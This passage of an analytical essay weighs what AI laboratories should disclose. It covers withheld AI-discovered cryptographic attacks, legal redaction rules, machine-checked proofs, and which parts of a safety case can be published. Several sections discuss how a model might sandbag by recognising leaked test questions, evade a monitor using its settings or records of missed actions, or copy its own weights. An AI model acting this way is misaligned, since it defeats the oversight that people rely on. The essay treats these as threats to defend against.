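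Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain them in public without putting anyone at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The two decisions are consistent with a policy of withholding an attack only when it threatens real systems, and together they are better evidence of good faith than either is alone.

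### What the public could and could not work out

Within hours of the NSA's warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic software in the Go programming language, had worked out from its wording which algorithms it was probably about. Much of the encryption and many of the digital signatures on the internet are based on elliptic curves. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the NSA told operators to look for algorithms it hadn't approved, and gave as an example any elliptic curve other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. That included the smaller and more common 256-bit curves, such as P-256. The NSA didn't list the older RSA method among the things to look for, and it accepted RSA with long keys as a stopgap. It also allowed a combination of old and new methods that it had always advised against, which Valsorda took as a sign of hurry. Since the NSA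 reported no progress in building quantum computers, he thought the attack must run on ordinary ones. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

This is a good inference, but the main clue is weaker than it looks. Cook (2026) pointed out in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the NSA had recommended P-384 for years, so a list that leaves out P-256 could simply be the agency's usual advice. The other clues help, and so does Schneier's report that a source he considered reliable told him P-256 was broken. But rumours were spreading so fast that no outsider could tell whether these pieces of evidence were independent or repeated the same story.

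Cook, a mathematician who works as a consultant, described the most precise rumour and calculated what it would mean. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. They had believed that an elliptic curve key of N bits gives N/2 bits of security. According to the rumour, a new algorithm reduces this to N/3:

- a 256-bit key would give about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so an attack would take about 2^(128 − 85.3), or seven trillion, times less work
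- a 384-bit key would give 128 bits, which is what people thought they were getting from a 256-bit key

Cook roughly estimated that an attack at 85 bits might still cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. An intelligence agency could pay that, but an ordinary criminal couldn't. The rumour therefore fits what Whitehouse said about criminals and national security, but any sufficiently expensive attack would fit equally well, so this doesn't confirm the rumour.

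| Question | What officials or the companies said | What others thought |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real weakness? | Yes, and it is new and valid | Few people doubted it |
| Which algorithms? | Some in current use, but not the post-quantum standards | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves (Valsorda) |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | No answer | Probably not (Valsorda) |
| How bad is it? | No immediate threat to the public | By rumour, 85 bits of security instead of 128 (Cook) |
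| Who found it first? | Two companies, separately, in recent months | Some people suspected that the NSA had known for years |

So the public could be fairly sure that the weakness existed. Britain's confirmation carried some weight because a second government was staking its reputation on the claim, but Britain had learned of the weakness from its US partner through classified channels, and outsiders had no test they could repeat. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody outside could tell whether the flaw had only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind the ciphers or had cracked the ciphers completely. They therefore could not check the companies' claim that the public was in no immediate danger.

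The silence also did harm. Johnson described an "information vacuum" full of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be exposed within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A US official felt the need to say, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

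Experts also received conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but couldn't give details. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for a while. An engineer whose equipment couldn't yet run the new standards had to decide whether to use RSA as a stopgap or get rid of it too. The NSA answered that question in its guidance but gave no reason, so the engineer had to trust an agency that many cryptographers don't trust.

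The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian made the strongest complaints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He warned that panic could lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can knock important systems offline. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had posted a single short statement that named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. As he understood it, the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. He wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

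Hiding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify than hiding the methods. Knowing a name does help attackers a little, because they learn where to look and that there is something to find. But if Valsorda guessed right, any capable attacker could have read the name on his website on the day of the warning. The secrecy would then have kept it mainly from people who don't read cryptographers' blogs, including many who had to decide what to upgrade.

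How long the secrecy will last also matters. When researchers warn a software maker privately, the prospect of publication is part of what makes the company act, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their findings. Soghoian adds that, according to a Reuters report on 6 December, the NSA had already stopped the companies' research on cryptography and had proposed rules that would require security clearances for any further work and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. Public safety can easily justify a short delay, but letting an agency that breaks codes decide what the public learns about broken codes needs a much stronger justification.

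### What the law lets developers withhold

Lawmakers have accepted most of the laboratories' grounds for secrecy, but some want developers to justify what they withhold. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and requires reports on new frontier models. Developers may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, and they must keep the full text for five years.

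The duty to explain redactions has a loophole, since developers have to explain them only as far as the concern behind each redaction permits. A company could say that even describing the missing passage would be dangerous, and readers couldn't tell whether this was true. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a company from redacting a report to the point where it misleads readers.

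The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, listed similar grounds for redaction and added the privacy of employees and customers. That version also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law and have it take effect on 1 January 2027.

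The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies that sign the chapter send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and unlike California, the code doesn't require them to justify each omission to the public.

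None of these rules lists the risk of speeding up other developers as a separate ground for removing a passage. A company that removes one for this reason would have to call it a trade secret or a matter of public safety, and those labels suggest quite different motives. Embarrassment is not a ground under the rules, but the company mostly decides, at least at first, which ground applies.

### One label for hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

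Critics of secrecy can accept that some details are dangerous. Their main reply is that outside readers can't tell whether the label "confidential" covers a dangerous recipe, a profitable method or an awkward fact.

In the December statement, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Publishing the methods is obviously dangerous, but it's less clear why publishing the dates would be. Foreign rivals might learn from them how quickly American models were improving, which would help justify secrecy. The public might also learn how long the companies and the government had known about the problem before they warned anyone, which would be a motive for secrecy but not a justification. The companies didn't explain why they withheld the dates, and both reasons may apply.

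One remedy is for the company to give a reason for each redaction instead of one for the whole document, since different reasons justify different periods of secrecy. A dangerous method may need to stay secret until people have replaced whatever it attacks, or for much longer if nobody can. A trade secret loses its value as rivals catch up, so the company could agree to publish it after a year or two. If a passage is only embarrassing, the company would have to invent a reason and risk being caught if anyone else saw the original.

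That last condition matters most. When METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's report, it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place and that the missing material fell under the two stated reasons. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rule out the worst explanation of the gaps. Nobody could do the same for the December discoveries, because the people who had seen the evidence couldn't discuss it. The value of such a check depends on what the reviewer may publish, which reviewers have to negotiate with the companies.

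Even an honest reviewer will struggle with passages that are both dangerous and embarrassing. Suppose the invented laboratory finds that a simple trick gets past its monitor. The laboratory has a real reason to hide the trick, because publishing it would help misusers, but the trick is also the most important thing a critic could learn about the safety case. The laboratory could withhold the trick and still disclose that the monitor failed, how often it failed and whether anyone has fixed it. If it removes the whole passage as a hazard, it is right that the trick is dangerous, but readers will still believe the 98% figure.

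## The case for trusting machine-checked proofs that people cannot read

Outside critics and confidential reviewers get tired, and a company can choose friendly ones or show them only part of the evidence. If a safety argument takes the form of a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead. The check works as well on three million lines as on three, and the author's motives don't affect the result. Mathematicians have argued for about fifty years over whether such a check is good enough, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies gave them hundreds of new examples.

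### How a proof assistant works

Someone who uses a proof assistant first writes the theorem in a formal language, whose rules are so strict that a program can tell exactly what each line means. The proof is stored as a tree in which each branching point names a rule and the earlier results it applies to. The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, checks whether the rules permit each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

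The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that code was correct, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
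  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The first line states that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. This needs a proof, obvious as it looks, because Lean defines addition with only two rules, and both concern the number on the right of the plus sign. The rules are n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. Neither is a rule for a zero on the left.

The second line covers the case where n is 0. By the definition, 0 + 0 is 0, so the two sides are identical, and the line proves them equal by `rfl` (short for reflexivity), the rule that anything equals itself.

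The third line proves the case for k + 1 from the proof for k. That proof gives 0 + k = k, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds one to both sides, which gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. By the definition, the left side is the same as 0 + (k + 1), so this is the equation needed. The proof for each number relies only on the proof for the number below, and the chain stops at zero, so the argument isn't circular even though the theorem appears to rely on itself. Lean translates the chain into its built-in rule of induction before the kernel checks it. If the third line also used `rfl`, Lean would reject the proof, because the definition alone doesn't turn 0 + k into k.

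Real proofs are much longer, partly because the kernel doesn't allow skipped steps. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a proof about randomised algorithms that he finds beautiful because it comes down to a single formula. One step needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which is false for some small inputs (if k is 2 and n is 3, it comes to 9/8). People ignore these cases on paper, but a Lean proof has to handle them separately. It also has to establish that a computer can evaluate the formula in a reasonable time, which Fortnow had thought so obvious that he left it out when he explained the proof on his blog.

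The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. A commenter on Fortnow's blog put it at around 1,000 for some proofs about Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that theorists study. At that rate, a ten-page argument becomes 10,000 pages of formal steps, which is more than anyone will read.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

The de Bruijn factor is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first languages for computer-checked mathematics in the late 1960s. The logician Henk Barendregt later named a more important idea after him, the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if it produces proofs that a simple, separate program can check. A sceptic who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker and run it on the same proof.

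Arithmetic is lopsided in the same way. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, anybody can check by multiplying them, no matter who made the suggestion. Likewise, the software that searches for a proof can be enormous and full of mistakes as long as the checker is sound. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is only about 400 lines of code, so a competent programmer can read all of it.

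The check therefore doesn't depend on whether the author is an honest mathematician, a careless one or an AI that wants to deceive people. A dishonest author could still look for a bug in the kernel, or prove a different statement from the one people think was proved, but can't get an ordinary false step past the check. In a safety case, by contrast, an author who wants a particular answer has hundreds of places to exaggerate.

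### Proofs too long for anyone to survey

Well before most mathematicians had heard of proof assistants, computers began producing proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, a result known as the four colour theorem. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours ruling out the arrangements one at a time.

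The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and take it in as a whole. Nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, and he thought accepting it was closer to accepting an experiment. Neil Robertson and three colleagues later tried to verify the proof, soon gave up and wrote a new one, which also needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, completed a formal proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq's kernel checked both the reasoning and the computation.

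Thomas Hales had even more trouble with the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. His 1998 proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem".

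The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had begun a formal version, which he and a large team finished in August 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle. It took more than a decade of extra work to remove the last 1% of doubt and confirm that the theorem was true, as nearly everyone had expected. But the referees had been unable to remove that doubt at all, even with a famous problem, a cooperative author and four years to work on it.

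The longest of these proofs answers a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had asked whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue without making all three members of any triple the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Anyone can easily check their colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 by looking for a triple of one colour. Proving that no such colouring exists up to 7,825 meant ruling out 2^7825 possibilities. Even with shortcuts, this took 800 processors two days and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

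At one 3,000-character page a minute, a person would need about 127,000 years without sleep to read the proof. But a separate program can check it without any information about how the search worked, and other researchers later repeated the check with a checker they had proved correct.

### The AI proofs of 2026

The main obstacle to formal proof used to be the labour involved, and AI has removed most of that labour. Fortnow notes that Anthropic finished a full formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem early in September 2026 and "hardly caused a stir". On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. The equations do break down in rare cases, where they make a fluid's speed infinite.

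The write-up ran to 166 pages. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how many hours people would have needed to formalise it. His rule of thumb was 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook, and he assumed that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page, which makes 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison overstates the saving, because the 17 hours are clock time with a great many machines running, but the saving is still huge.

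Few people could have read and absorbed such a proof in its first week. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians' confidence in it came from the Lean check, and Scientific American wrote that the check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Researchers had also begun to use Lean to claim results before writing anything readable. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, announced three results that Lean had verified, but he held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished.

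On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems and, according to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, solved fewer than a tenth. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech et al. considered normal for difficult mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

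The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October is the best example of how a machine check and human readers can divide the work. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the puzzle involves three variables and requires, for example, that the first be true or the second false or the third true. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

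To refute the hypothesis, someone has to find a method whose exponent, divided by n, eventually falls below any c. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a constant in the exponent and some smaller factors. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction multiplying n is 1 when n is 2^16, one half when n is 2^256 and one sixteenth when n is 2^65536. It falls extremely slowly, but it does approach zero, so the hypothesis is false.

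OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough. The next day Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, posted a note titled *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He read the formal statement and confirmed that it correctly expressed the intended result, but he didn't judge the proof. The method should work this way, with a person reading the few lines that state the theorem and Lean's kernel checking the rest.

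Anthropic's own refutation appears in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the result also has a Lean proof. The website hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's as the place to start for understanding the result. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page version that they called "elementary and self-contained". They credited themselves with the main ideas, but Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they also used ChatGPT extensively. Fortnow had made up his mind without waiting for these simpler proofs. On 28 October he wrote that he hadn't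 verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

### The case for doing without readers

Mathematicians read much less than every line of a proof, but people who insist on readable proofs often compare machine checks with an ideal reader who goes through them all. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several of the most important results in his own field, even after hearing their authors give talks on them. He trusted the authors and trusted that someone else had read the papers.

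People sometimes trust a readable proof because they assume somebody else has read it carefully, when nobody has. A proof that a kernel has checked is a better reason for belief, even if people cannot read it. Around 1990, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, published a false theorem with a colleague. Another mathematician produced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that a difficult argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail", and he spent much of the rest of his career on computer-checked mathematics.

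A kernel also addresses both worries behind the demand for open safety arguments. It catches mistakes that the author missed, and its verdict isn't affected by flattery, money or fatigue. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a good critic who was certain to study a company's argument raised an outsider's confidence in it from 61% to 86%. A kernel always checks the whole proof, and if it catches 999 out of 1,000 false proofs, the same formula gives 99.9%. That figure covers only faults in the reasoning, because a kernel doesn't check whether the statement proved is the one that needed proving.

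It may also be unreasonable to demand a short explanation for every truth. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some theorems have short proofs in one logical system but only enormously long ones in a weaker system. Nobody knows a short reason why the colouring of Pythagorean triples fails at 7,825, and there may not be one. A large AI model is at least as messy as that problem. People who accept only the safety proofs they can read might have to reject every proof about a system worth worrying about.

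This case is convincing for arguments that are proofs. It does not extend to the invented laboratory's 200 failed attempts or its 98% detection rate, which are measurements. A kernel could confirm that the laboratory's arithmetic was correct, which nobody doubted, but it could not confirm the measurements themselves.

### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic argument against relying on machine-checked proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Computer scientists at the time hoped to prove programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo and his colleagues replied that a proof alone doesn't convince mathematicians. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who repeat it to others, look for simpler versions and use the result in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. The three thought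 a proof that a program is correct would never deserve the same confidence, because such proofs are too long and boring for anyone to treat this way.

Events have gone against them on correctness. Experts believed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two days, before the social process had got very far. Henry Yuen had a similar experience when an AI proved a stronger form of a theorem he had published in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct before he understood it, because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and he expected to need some time to digest it.

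Another of their points has held up better. They imagined a programmer whose software reports that a program is "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program meets its formal requirements, but not how dependable or safe it is, or what will happen when it goes beyond the limits that the requirements assumed. People learn these things by discussing and using a result, and a proof checker's kernel does not check for them.

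### What mathematicians want besides correctness

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston gave a different reason for wanting readable proofs. He thought the quarrel over the four colour theorem showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, a mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics, and theorems are one way to do that.

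Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of slicing spaces into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject, telling each other that he was cleaning it out. His theorems were correct, but his write-ups gave others little to build on. When he moved to another field, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and the field grew.

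AI companies could now do to much of mathematics what Thurston did to foliations. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists including Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. In June the International Mathematical Union had endorsed a more general statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, welcomed it because "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" (quoted by Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

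In 2020 Scholze asked volunteers to check one of his own theorems in Lean because he wasn't sure of the proof. They succeeded, and he said the project had also helped him see why the argument worked. So formal proof can add to understanding when people do the formalising and talk to each other about it, but an AI that produces the same file overnight skips that process.

OpenAI has more or less conceded the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the October manuscripts "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to turn the data into understanding. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help study the refutation of their hypothesis. The physicist David Gross is chairing a similar group on OpenAI's results in quantum field theory, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills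 Working Group*.

Reading an AI's proof can be thankless work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes trying to read an AI's solution to a problem the researcher had posed. The solution was superficially well written, but it offered little intuition and a lot of new notation. The AI seemed to have pushed on long after a human would have looked for something simpler. The researcher decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch, though knowing which way the answer came out did help.

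Universities and conferences have started to test understanding separately from correctness. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of its last two years. For 2027, its committee limited authors to five papers each and required every paper to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The public list of submissions has reached 1,665.

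Hiring committees have the same difficulty. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports that a group of theory professors wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and question the candidate about them in more depth, perhaps at a blackboard. He says an AI could conduct the interview but suspects departments would feel queasy about that.

None of these rules makes a theorem more likely to be true, because an author can explain a false proof well on video and be unable to explain a correct one that Lean accepts. People can also check a proof by hand without being able to explain it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," he writes. He understood the theorem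 only years later, when he and a colleague found another way to prove it.

### When a safety engineer needs to understand the proof

Thurston and the Fields medallists were writing about the purpose of mathematics, but a safety argument has a different purpose. People study the stress calculations for a bridge to find out whether it is safe, not to gain insight. A driver has no reason to care that the proof is ugly if a kernel has checked the right statement about the right bridge.

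Engineers have more reason to care, because they can see what else follows from an argument when they understand it. The Lean proof established that OpenAI's algorithm eventually beats trying every setting of the variables. Szeider used the paper's own choices of parameters to work out when. The version that achieves the advertised speed tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. The visible universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm will never save anyone time. Fortnow pointed out that the result also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Both limits matter to anyone who might rely on the theorem, but someone told only that it was verified would not learn about them.

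Understanding matters even more when a system changes. Suppose an AI proves that a control program never opens a valve above a certain pressure, and a month later an engineer has to alter the program. If the engineer understands the proof, it may be obvious which changes are harmless. Otherwise, the engineer can ask the AI for a new proof and have the kernel check it, which may take only a few hours. But if the AI can't find a proof, the change might have made the program dangerous, or the program might still be safe and the proof too hard to find. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine tenths of the open problems it tried in October, and nobody can tell from such a failure whether the statement is false.

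## Which parts of a safety argument can be published without weakening it

Most of a safety case isn't a proof, so a proof-checking kernel can't verify it, and a laboratory still has to decide how much of it to let people read. Kerckhoffs advised armies facing the same decision about a cipher to put everything that had to stay secret into the key and assume the enemy had the rest. A laboratory could do the same with the parts of its safety case that contain something like a key.

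### Why a key is a good thing to keep secret

A modern encryption key can be as short as 16 random bytes. Its users can replace it quickly without changing their software. If it leaks, they know that whoever has it can read only the messages it protects.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but everyone the trespasser warns will walk around it. Most tricks fail this way when people can attack repeatedly and share what they learn. A key keeps working because each user has a different one, so learning Bob's key doesn't help an attacker read Alice's messages.

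A cipher's design can take years to replace, and nobody can predict how much an attacker would gain by learning it.

### The invented safety case, part by part

| Part | Small? | Easy to replace? | Known effect if it leaks? | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and reasoning | Fairly | No | Yes, attackers gain little | A design |
| Test results | Yes | No | Yes for totals, less so for details | A design |
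| Held-out test questions | Fairly | Yes, at a cost | Yes | A key |
| Monitor settings | Yes | Yes | Only if someone measures it | Partly a key |
| Data filter | No | No | No | A design |
| Rest of the training method | No | No | Rivals gain, but the argument is no weaker | A trade secret |

The claims and reasoning are the easiest part to publish. An attacker learns little from reading that a monitor would probably catch the model, but a critic can notice that the laboratory multiplied 1.5% by 2% as if the model's skill and its ability to avoid detection were independent.

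Totals from tests are usually safe to publish, but the details may not be. If staff test a monitor with 500 planted bad actions and it misses ten, the records of those ten show how to get past it. The laboratory can publish the totals immediately and the records once it has fixed the weakness.

Held-out test questions, which the laboratory keeps off the internet and out of its training data, are the part of a safety argument most like cryptographic keys. If they leak, a model that wants to look harmless could recognise them and fail on purpose. Suppose half of the 200 attempts used leaked questions. The laboratory would have to discard those, leaving 100 failures and raising the upper bound on the model's success rate from 1.5% to 3.0%. It could restore the original bound by writing 100 new questions and testing again, but only if it found out about the leak, and good questions are expensive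 to write. Critics also need some way to judge questions they can't see. One solution is to publish a tenth of the questions after each round of tests and write replacements, choosing the tenth at random so that the laboratory can't show only its best.

Monitor settings, such as the suspicion score that triggers an alarm, are small, and an engineer can change them in minutes. But the 98% catch rate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would do against someone who knew the settings. Access to a detector can help an attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, a system that could both write fake news and detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's own articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

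The laboratory can measure how much a leak would weaken the monitor by giving the settings to a team that tries to evade it. If the monitor catches only 70% of the team's attempts, the chance that an attempt both succeeds and escapes notice is about 0.45% (1.5% multiplied by 30%), rather than 0.03%. The laboratory may still want to hide the settings, but the safety case should use 0.45%, because that figure doesn't depend on secrecy. This is probably the best use of Kerckhoffs's principle here, because the laboratory can test the argument even if it never publishes the settings.

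The laboratory could also add a check that has a proper key. Suppose staff read a random 10% of the model's work sessions each day. If copying the weights takes 20 sessions, the chance that staff read none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The laboratory can publish this rule because it doesn't reveal which sessions staff will read. Only the random choice, which is the key, has to stay secret, and staff make a new one every day.

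Unlike a cryptographic key, the data filter may take a long description, and replacing it means training a new model. But the filter doesn't depend much on secrecy, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge still lacks it after outsiders learn how the filter works. The list of removed documents would be the most dangerous thing to publish. The laboratory could withhold that list and still publish the general kinds of material it removed and how much the filter missed in tests.

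The rest of the training method is mostly a commercial secret. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as largely independent considerations. If a rival copies a cheap way to train models, the laboratory loses money, but its safety case is no less sound. Speeding up every other developer may be dangerous, but that doesn't affect whether this argument is correct.

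### Misusers, thieves, competitors, the model and plain error

How much secrecy helps also depends on the threat. Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without learning it is there. If the laboratory sold its model to the public, a monitor that immediately refused bad requests would be like the pit, because misusers could rephrase a request until it worked. A monitor that quietly alerted staff would be more like the camera, and its settings could stay secret much longer.

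Thieves who want the model's weights can't experiment freely, since a failed break-in may alert the laboratory or put them in prison. Details of the laboratory's network defences are therefore worth hiding. Secrecy also slows competitors, but they only want to copy the laboratory's work, so its safety case doesn't have to withstand them.

The main adversary in the hypothetical safety case is the model itself. It may get only one serious attempt at copying its weights, so a monitor with secret settings could work well. But the laboratory wants to use the model on its internal computers, which may also hold the monitor's code. Redacting the public version of the safety case doesn't hide the monitor's settings from a model that can read the original. And if engineers penalise the model in training for whatever the monitor catches, they give it a chance to practise evading the monitor.

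Keeping a safety argument secret does not correct its errors. If skill and stealth are correlated, the laboratory's 0.03% is wrong regardless of who has seen it. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that software is vulnerable because of the flaw in it, not the particular attack that somebody finds.

### When openness helps attack and defence equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, publishing a system's design helps attackers and defenders equally.

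The proof starts from the way software improves with testing. Suppose a fault makes a program fail ε times an hour on average, and testers remove each fault when they find it. The chance that the fault survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that is ε × e^(−εt). After 1,000 hours of testing:

- a fault that causes a failure every 10 hours has almost certainly gone
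- a fault that causes one every 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of surviving, and contributes 0.00037 failures an hour
- a fault that causes one every 100,000 hours has probably survived, but contributes only 0.00001

Most of the remaining failures therefore come from faults that take about as long to appear as the testers have spent looking. Adding up a large number of faults, from common to very rare, gives approximately

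failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the program was to begin with. Progress is slow, since testers have to double their total hours to halve the failure rate.

Suppose that faults are five times harder to find without the source code (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems), that K is 1, and that the testers work for 10,000 hours. If everyone can see the code, an attacker then needs 10,000 hours on average to find a fault. If nobody can see it, the testers have done the equivalent of 2,000 hours of testing with the code, so they leave five times as much for the attacker to find. But the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed, and so again needs 10,000 hours on average.

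A laboratory could reply that its own staff can see everything. If the testers have the code and the attacker doesn't, the attacker needs 50,000 hours, which is a good argument for secrecy. But Anderson pointed out that commercial software has thousands of outside testers who, even without the code, soon do far more testing than the insiders did. Few safety cases have that many outside testers, so publishing the parts an attacker could exploit is worthwhile only if it attracts enough critics to multiply the total amount of testing by more than five.

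The calculation is different for accidents. If testers work without the code, the program they leave fails every 2,000 hours in ordinary use instead of every 10,000. Secrecy slows the testers but doesn't make accidents less frequent, because a fault can cause an accident before anyone finds it.

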